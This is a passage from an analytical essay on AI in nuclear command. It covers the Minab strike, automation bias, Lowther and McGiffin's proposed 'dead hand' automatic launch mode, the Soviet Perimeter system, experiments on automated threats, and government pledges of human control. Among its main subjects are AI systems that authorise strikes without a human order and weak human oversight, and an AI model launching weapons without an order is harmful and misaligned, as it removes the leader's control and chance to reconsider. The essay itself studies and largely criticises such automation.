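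Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, which also draws on Bloomberg, adds that the order for an overwhelming air assault left less time to finalise the targets. Officials said some staff had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the data or for finding faults in it, and that no evidence showed its software had caused the mistake.

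The Pentagon had still not published the inquiry by 23 October, when EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) described AI's role as unresolved. The article cites Bloomberg as reporting that Maven had recommended the site as a target. David Petraeus, a retired general, said he believed a person had made the final decision. No public evidence so far shows that the software chose the target on its own or mistook the school for a military building in an image.

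If the officials' account is right, the strike supports Agahi's warning about unverified intelligence but is weaker evidence that AI misinterprets data. The staff seem to have assumed that the information was up to date because they received no alert. The aircraft experiments did not test this kind of automation bias, because people could change an answer only after receiving advice. In a nuclear crisis, an officer could make the same mistake by assuming that software would have flagged an old report about a rival's missile bases.

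Commanders in the war seem to have used the time that AI saved to hit more targets rather than to examine each one for longer. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. In Minab, a faster analysis of the database would have produced the same wrong answer sooner, because the correct information was in another system.

### What a leader does with more time

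A president facing an incoming attack has one main decision to make, so is less tempted to use the time saved by faster assessment to make more decisions. More updates and options could still take up that time. Some workshop participants feared that AI analysis would encourage leaders to decide sooner, leaving them less time than before.

In laboratory experiments, people under severe time limits look at less of the available information, which gives some support to the idea that more time would help. But neither these experiments nor Weiner and Kütt's simulation shows that a president would decide better with ten minutes than with seven.

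Officials could protect the extra time with procedural rules, such as one forbidding anyone on the call to ask for a decision until the radar data had arrived or the last moment for a launch order was near. Higgins similarly thinks AI should support the decision without necessarily speeding it up.

The way software presents its findings could influence leaders' decisions as much as the time available does. The Federation of American Scientists gives the example of a green box that reads "missile fueling identified" and a flashing red box that reads "missile launch preparation detected". Both could describe the same satellite image, but the second sounds much more urgent. The example is only an illustration, and the workshop called for more psychological research on how people respond to the framing of information and the arrangement of options.

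The West Point experiment offers some indirect evidence about the effect of wording. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that their adviser, whether AI or human, had been extensively tested. The description made almost no difference among the matched civilians. Paying attention to testing is sensible if the testing was relevant, but a nuclear warning tool might be described as extensively tested after thousands of trials that never included a real attack.

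The order of the outcomes could also matter, as a forecast invented by Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, shows. Robert Peters works at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. He imagines a model predicting how China would respond if the United States destroyed a naval base on Hainan island with conventional weapons:

| Chinese response | Chance |
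|---|---|
| Large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan | 68% |
| Nothing | 20% |
| Nuclear attack on the American base in Guam | 10% |
| Nuclear attack on Hawaii | 2% |

A list of outcomes ordered by likelihood would put the nuclear attacks at the bottom, while one ordered by severity would put them at the top. A summary could truthfully give either an 88 per cent chance of no nuclear response or about one chance in eight of a nuclear attack on American territory. A president with a minute to listen might hear only one version. Officials could reduce the influence of order and wording by fixing both in peacetime and requiring the two versions to appear together, much as Slovic and colleagues want "do not launch" to appear beside the strike options.

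### How rivals might respond

Reading a country's own warning sensors faster does not threaten anyone else's weapons, and a rival cannot make an ICBM fly much faster in response. This is the best reason to expect the extra time to last. But a rival could still move submarines closer to the coast, raise its alert level or plan to fire earlier in a crisis, perhaps because it cannot see what the software is for. Workshop participants worried that states would assume the worst, for instance that an adversary had connected its warning system to an automated launch.

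Such suspicion already seems to exist between China and the United States. The workshop's report says each assumes that the other's pursuit of AI in nuclear command will put it at a disadvantage. Some experts at the workshop thought China was enlarging its arsenal because it feared for the survival of its forces, and American AI that could find mobile launchers in images might add to that fear.

Shanahan judges that the risks of greatly speeding up nuclear decisions, or of reducing human involvement in a launch, probably outweigh the benefits. A supporter of faster assessment could agree, because the aim is to let the leader decide more slowly. But Shanahan also warns that the mere perception that a country is bringing AI into its nuclear command could be destabilising, and an adversary would react to that perception even if the real aim was to give the leader more time.

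Higgins suggests that nuclear powers publish their policies on AI, agree on definitions and strengthen their crisis communications to avoid a race to automate. These steps could ease some suspicion, but rivals could not check a published policy against secret software. Supporters could argue that rivals will use AI to speed up their own attacks anyway, a danger that Admiral Correll has raised. In that case, American AI might only restore time that leaders would otherwise lose.

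### Early in a crisis and in the last minutes

The case for AI is stronger when people have hours or days to check its work. Speakers at the Federation of American Scientists workshop were more concerned about outputs meant to support a rapid decision than about outputs that people can validate without time pressure. An analyst who sees a computer-generated warning of missile preparations can ask for another satellite image the next day, but an officer who receives such a warning after a launch may have time only to compare it with a second sensor.

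Peters's proposal mostly concerns this earlier period. He wants AI to help planners judge how far the United States could go in a conventional war without provoking a nuclear response, and to compare possible replies if China used a nuclear weapon first. People would weigh the forecast alongside other inputs and would still choose the targets and the course of action. He argues that if AI predicts an adversary's reactions better than people do, it would be irresponsible not to use it.

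It would be very hard to test whether AI predicts them better. In his example, the model gives a 2 per cent chance of a nuclear attack on Hawaii. If the true chance were 10 per cent, ten identical crises would still pass without such an attack about 35 per cent of the time. Ten crises without an attack would therefore be weak evidence of which figure was right, and no such crisis has ever happened. The forecast could still be useful if it drew attention to a reaction that planners had overlooked, but nobody would have tested whether the percentages were as precise as they looked.

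Using AI early is also risky, because everyone may believe an unchecked error by the time missiles are in the air. Shanahan points out that leaders may not know that AI has shaped their understanding of a situation, and that in a real crisis there may be no time to ask. He is also concerned about AI in ordinary intelligence and conventional weapons systems whose output eventually reaches nuclear planners. He wants analysts to disclose any use of generative AI, which produces text or images, in assessments that support nuclear options.

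Agahi likewise wants AI to support human judgement, not replace it. She warns that AI assessments could influence decisions, citing a 2025 paper on nuclear escalation risk from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Higgins, writing for the same centre as Agahi, adds that leaders should always be able to check an AI conclusion against an independent source, and that the warning system should keep working if the AI fails.

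After a launch, software is best suited to jobs whose results an officer can check at a glance. For example, after June 1980 NORAD added an automatic comparison of outgoing warnings with sensor data.

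## Automated retaliation and the meaning of human control

A government could also avoid having to decide within a few minutes by choosing its response in advance and letting a machine carry it out. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists in nuclear deterrence, proposed this in their August 2019 article "America Needs a 'Dead Hand'". The name recalls the dead man's switch on a tram, which stops the vehicle if the driver lets go. A nuclear dead hand would also be triggered by losing the people in charge, but it would start an action rather than stop one.

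Lowther and McGiffin wrote that the United States "may need to develop" an automated response system based on AI (quoted in Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025, *Out of the Loop*). Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, described the plan as giving AI "control over the launch button". Five years later, Lowther and McGiffin described the system more exactly in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks. After the election, in peacetime, the president would go through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. During an attack, the software would run in either manual or automatic mode. In manual mode, it would process warning data faster and show the president the stored choice that fits best. In automatic mode, it would detect the incoming weapons, find the closest stored choice and itself authorise the strike.

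### The argument and the objections

Lowther and McGiffin's reasoning has five steps:

1. New weapons and growing arsenals leave the United States less time to detect an attack and respond.
2. A president with less than ten minutes and no practice may choose badly or not choose at all.
3. An enemy who expects this is more likely to attack or to make threats.
4. The president would choose better in peacetime.
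5. Software can recognise an attack and match it to the right choice reliably enough to act alone.

According to Field, the 2019 article blamed the shortage of time on hypersonic missiles, stealthy cruise missiles and weaponised AI. Stealthy cruise missiles are the most serious of these, but a system that waits to detect incoming weapons cannot respond to missiles that nobody detects. The later article adds the growth of the Chinese and North Korean arsenals, but while more warheads could threaten more silos at once, they would not arrive any sooner. A rebuttal in War on the Rocks called the 2019 proposal "a recipe for disaster" and accused Lowther and McGiffin of misreading current trends, assessing nuclear threats unrealistically and expecting too much of automation.

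Their point about practice is much stronger. They write that the command system holds regular exercises without the president, so a real attack would be "on-the-job training at its worst". Chambers and colleagues found a similar lack of preparation among senior advisers. A peacetime conference on possible attacks would help any president, and the United States could hold one without building an automatic mode.

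The deterrence claim that a slow president invites attack holds only if a slow response would be weak. Submarines at sea, which the restatement does not mention, could still retaliate the next day. A defender of the proposal could answer that submarines need orders, and that an attack might kill the president or cut communications. That would justify a system that checks whether the president has survived before it authorises a strike. But the proposed automatic mode would authorise one on detecting incoming weapons, when the president might still be alive and reachable by telephone.

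Automated retaliation would remove the president's chance to reconsider. Lowther and McGiffin reply that the president would switch the system to automatic only in a crisis and would warn the enemy, which they hope would encourage restraint. Officers already write American war plans in advance, which a defender could cite as a precedent, but the president now picks one of those plans, or none, after hearing what has happened.

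Suppose the American president has stored a limited reply to an attack by 10 missiles and a large reply to an attack by 200, and the software detects 90. Which stored attack the software treats as closest depends on how a programmer has weighted the number of missiles, their targets and the country that fired them. If the Russian president then calls to say that a rogue commander launched the missiles, the American president could judge whether to believe him, but the software could take the call into account only if someone had programmed it for that case in peacetime. Lowther and McGiffin accept that presidents may seem unlikely to choose responses in advance, but say nobody can know because nobody has tried it.

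To guard against false alarms, they want to keep redundancies such as the two-sensor rule and have several algorithms of different design do each job. The system would pass on a result if all the algorithms agreed; otherwise, a person would have to step in.

As with sensors, this works only if the errors are independent. If each of three independent algorithms mistakes harmless data for an attack once in 1,000 times, all three will be wrong together once in a billion times. But suppose that one set of data in 100,000 is a simulated attack that has entered the live system, as happened in November 1979. All three algorithms could then mistake the simulation for a real attack, and they would be wrong together 10,000 times as often. When the algorithms disagree, a person must still decide within a few minutes, which the automatic mode was supposed to make unnecessary.

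The two modes would share most of their software, so a government that built the manual mode to aid the president would already have much of what it needed for a dead hand. The Arms Control Association's *‘Skynet’ Revisited* makes a similar point about earlier Pentagon plans, which included "essential building blocks" for a highly automated command system, though they looked nothing like the computers in films.

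### What Perimeter did

The term "dead hand" comes from a Soviet system for nuclear retaliation. A Council on Foreign Relations article that draws on David Hoffman's 2009 book *The Dead Hand* says Soviet officials in the early 1980s considered a fully automatic version, in which a computer alone would order retaliation if an American strike had killed the leadership. The system they deployed, Perimeter, was only partly automatic.

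According to *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), once someone had activated Perimeter, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether it still had a link to the leadership. If the link was dead, it treated the leaders as dead and passed launch authority to a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker.

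Lowther and McGiffin do not mention the official. In their account, the loss of contact leads to the launch of special missiles that transmit authorisation codes to the nuclear forces, which then fire. The two accounts are compatible if the official in the bunker launched those missiles. On that reading, Perimeter needed people for at least two steps, activating the system and ordering the strike. It is less clear how free the official was to refuse.

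| System | What triggers it | Who must act after the attack begins |
|---|---|---|
| Perimeter | Explosions on Soviet territory and a dead link to the leaders | An official in a bunker |
| Lowther and McGiffin's manual mode | Detection of incoming weapons | The president |
| Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode | Detection of incoming weapons | Nobody, unless the algorithms disagree |

Perimeter is a poor precedent for the automatic mode. Because it required explosions, it would not have retaliated on a false warning of incoming missiles. Lowther and McGiffin themselves say it appears to have let Soviet leaders ride out a first strike and still retaliate. A leader who trusts such a system has less reason to launch on warning, while the automatic mode would launch on warning by itself.

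Schwartz and Horowitz say Perimeter may still be active in some form. Published evidence is better for the Soviet period than for today, because Hoffman's book and the *Wired* article that Schwartz and Horowitz cite both date from 2009.

### Experiments on automated threats

Lowther and McGiffin want to tell an enemy in a crisis that the American response is automatic, so they must think handing the decision to a machine makes a threat more believable. Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz, two American political scientists, tested a version of this idea. Their theory starts from the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. A leader's threat against a nuclear-armed country is hard to believe because carrying it out would be suicidal,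 but a computer programmed to carry it out would do so anyway.

The scenario is set in 2030, when Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Vladimir Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version, Putin would make the final decision. In the other, Russian AI would launch automatically if warning systems detected NATO missiles or aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence have confirmed the order. The participants then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO carried out such an attack, and said whether they would support one.

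| Sample | Estimated chance of Russian nuclear use | Support for crossing the line | Perceived risk of an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the British public, September 2023 | 12.3 points higher with automation | Lower with automation | Over 13 points higher with automation |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher with automation | No significant difference | Higher with automation |
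| 117 members of parliament, October 2024 | About 39% in both versions | About 9 points lower with automation | No significant difference |

In the first study, 20 per cent of people strongly opposed crossing the line when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9 per cent when Putin kept the decision. The second study dropped the sentence saying whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision, because real systems might include an override. The members of parliament read this milder wording, and each saw both versions in random order.

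The politicians' answers are puzzling because automation made them less willing to cross the line without making them think a nuclear attack was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, and so wanted to avoid the worst outcome. They also suggest that a politician could more easily justify backing down from an unprecedented threat. They did not test either explanation directly, and a nine-point difference among 117 people is only about ten politicians.

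Making the threat explicit seems to matter more to politicians than automating it. In their 2025 draft, Schwartz and Horowitz report that the members of parliament first read a vague warning that did not mention nuclear use, and put the chance of a Russian nuclear attack at 34.3 per cent. Their estimate was 38.5 per cent after the explicit threat and 39.1 per cent after the automated one.

Schwartz and Horowitz call automated launch extremely dangerous and stress that their results are no reason to adopt it. They describe the results as somewhat inconsistent across the three studies, and the incentive to automate as "somewhat limited" given the estimates from members of parliament. They are less careful in the opening summary of *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (August 2026), where they write that automation made the threats more credible and respondents more willing to back down. Automation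 made the threats more credible to the two public samples, but not to the members of parliament.

The experiments also leave out the hardest part of making such a threat, which is proving that it is real. Participants learned from their own intelligence services that the system was on, but a real government would have to wonder whether Putin was bluffing or could still switch it off. If he could, he would not have given up the ability to back down.

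The results provide little evidence about whether the United States needs a dead hand. The scenario tests a threat to start a nuclear war in support of an invasion. That threat is hard to believe because carrying it out would be irrational. Lowther and McGiffin want to deter a nuclear attack on the United States. A threat to retaliate for such an attack is already much easier to believe, so automation would add less credibility. The August article calls Perimeter fundamentally defensive and warns that a similar machine could serve an aggressor.

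### Deciding, approving and failing to veto

Lowther and McGiffin say their system avoids giving AI the authority to decide, because the president has chosen every response. Whether the president would still be in control depends on what control means. A useful definition has to cover what the leader knows as well as who gives the order:

**A leader has control over a nuclear launch if no weapon is fired unless the leader orders it after learning of the situation, and if the leader has the options, information and time to reach a different decision.**

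If the leader is dead, the same test applies to whoever lawfully takes over. The automatic mode fails that test because the president gives the order before knowing what the attack is. The official in Perimeter's bunker would give the order after the explosions, but would know little beyond the sensor readings and the fact that the communications link had gone silent.

Suppose a leader has six minutes left in which to launch the silo missiles. The leader's only information is an AI assessment, made with 95 per cent confidence, that 200 missiles are heading for the silos. The leader's role could take three forms.

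In one arrangement, the software reports an attack and the leader decides how to respond, choosing from a list that includes waiting. The leader can spend four minutes asking which sensors detected the missiles and still have two minutes to choose. If the leader lets the deadline pass without answering, no missiles are launched. The leader controls the response but has no independent way to judge whether the attack is real, so this arrangement meets only part of the definition of human control.

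**Approving a recommendation.** The software also recommends a strike, and the leader answers yes or no. If the leader doesn't answer, there is still no launch. But the leader may never learn which alternatives the software rejected, or why, and must overrule the only available source to refuse. A leader who said yes after thirty seconds would satisfy a rule that a human must approve every launch, but would have contributed little else to the decision.

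If a system launches after six minutes unless the leader stops it, a leader who is asleep, cut off or still asking questions has in effect agreed to the launch. This does not meet the definition of human control, even if the leader is well informed, because the system can launch weapons without an order.

The difference between approval and a veto can be put in numbers. Let *u* be the chance that the leader gives no answer in time, and *a* the chance that a leader who does answer goes along with the strike. Then:

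**chance of launch if the leader must approve = (1 − *u*) × *a***

**chance of launch if the leader must veto = *u* + (1 − *u*) × *a***

Suppose *u* is 20 per cent, and *a* is 80 per cent in a real attack and 30 per cent in a false alarm that reaches the leader.

| | Leader must approve | Leader must veto |
|---|---|---|
| Launch after a real attack | 64% | 84% |
| Launch after a false alarm | 24% | 44% |

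The veto system adds 20 points in both rows because every silence leads to a launch. The gain in the first row is small for a country with submarines at sea and working links, since it could still retaliate later. Nothing can make up for the extra launches in the second row. The trade-off looks better to a government that expects an attack to destroy its leaders and links, but Perimeter dealt with that danger by passing the decision to another person.

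Automation bias would raise *a* in both rows, and would raise it more if the software recommends a strike. A second source of information could lower *a* for false alarms. Neither would change what happens when the leader is silent, so a government has to decide that separately.

### What governments have promised

In its 2022 nuclear review, the United States promised human involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. Pranay Vaddi said in the ChinaTalk interview that he thinks this was the first such promise by any of the five officially recognised nuclear powers. Britain and France adopted versions of it later that year. The American defence authorisation act for 2025 also calls for positive human action in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions, a step the automatic mode would leave out.

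The word "informing" extends the American promise beyond a ban on machines that launch weapons by themselves to cover the assessment the president receives. This part of the promise is becoming more important. In the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), director Daryl Kimball quotes the head of Strategic Command as saying in March 2026 that AI is "now integral" to the command's mission and helps interpret vast streams of data. Kimball worries that greater speed may weaken human oversight of both the decision and the plans behind it. The promise does not specify whether a person must check the software's conclusions or only pass them on.

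Chris McGuire, a former American official who worked on the policy, told ChinaTalk that Pentagon staff found the idea of such a promise odd in 2021, and that it entered the review almost because they had bigger concerns. He opposes a complete ban on AI in nuclear command but wants a firm rule for the first decision to use nuclear weapons. After that, he expects AI to make many decisions, possibly including some about further nuclear use. His approach is looser than the review's promise, which applies "in all cases". It would also leave humans little control over how a nuclear war grew or ended.

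On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that their countries would "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Vaddi calls this a shared intent rather than an agreement; it appeared in the same words in both governments' accounts of the meeting. The statement covers less than the American policy because it mentions the decision but not the information used to make it. Neither government defined human control, so a defender of a veto system could claim that it complies, and others could claim that a choice made in peacetime is enough.

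The most detailed international text is the UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (1 December 2025). It demands human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI, and urges nuclear powers to publish policies stating that these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". That wording would rule out a launch that goes ahead unless someone vetoes it, but Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states.

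The General Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, note that every nuclear-weapon state abstained or voted against it. The United States voted no, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Its delegation objected that a companion resolution on military AI could lead to centralised global control of the technology. The United Nations reports that the companion resolution passed by 167 votes to 5, with Russia and the United States voting against. An objection to UN oversight is not evidence of a plan to automate nuclear launch, and the American promise of 2022 is in some ways stricter than the first resolution.

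When the Assembly's disarmament debate returned to the question in October 2026, India's representative, Manish Tewari, said that the decision to use nuclear weapons "should be taken by humans", as News India Times reported in *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

| Commitment | Rules out launch unless vetoed? | Covers the AI assessment? |
|---|---|---|
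| United States, 2022 | Yes | Yes, but does not define the human role |
| Britain and France, 2022 | Probably | Yes, in similar words |
| United States and China, 2024 | Unclear | No |
| UN resolution, 2025 | Yes, but not binding | Yes, in general terms |
| India, 2026 | Yes, on a plain reading | No |

None of these texts requires a leader to have a second source of information or a minimum time to think. A leader who approved a single AI recommendation in thirty seconds could satisfy most of them. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for cooperative security agreements that turn the broad principle into operational safeguards. The Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) argues that rivalry and uneven commitments limit what the UN resolution can achieve. The most obvious gap is Russia, which built Perimeter and, according to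 Schwartz and Horowitz, has made no public pledge to keep nuclear weapons under human control.
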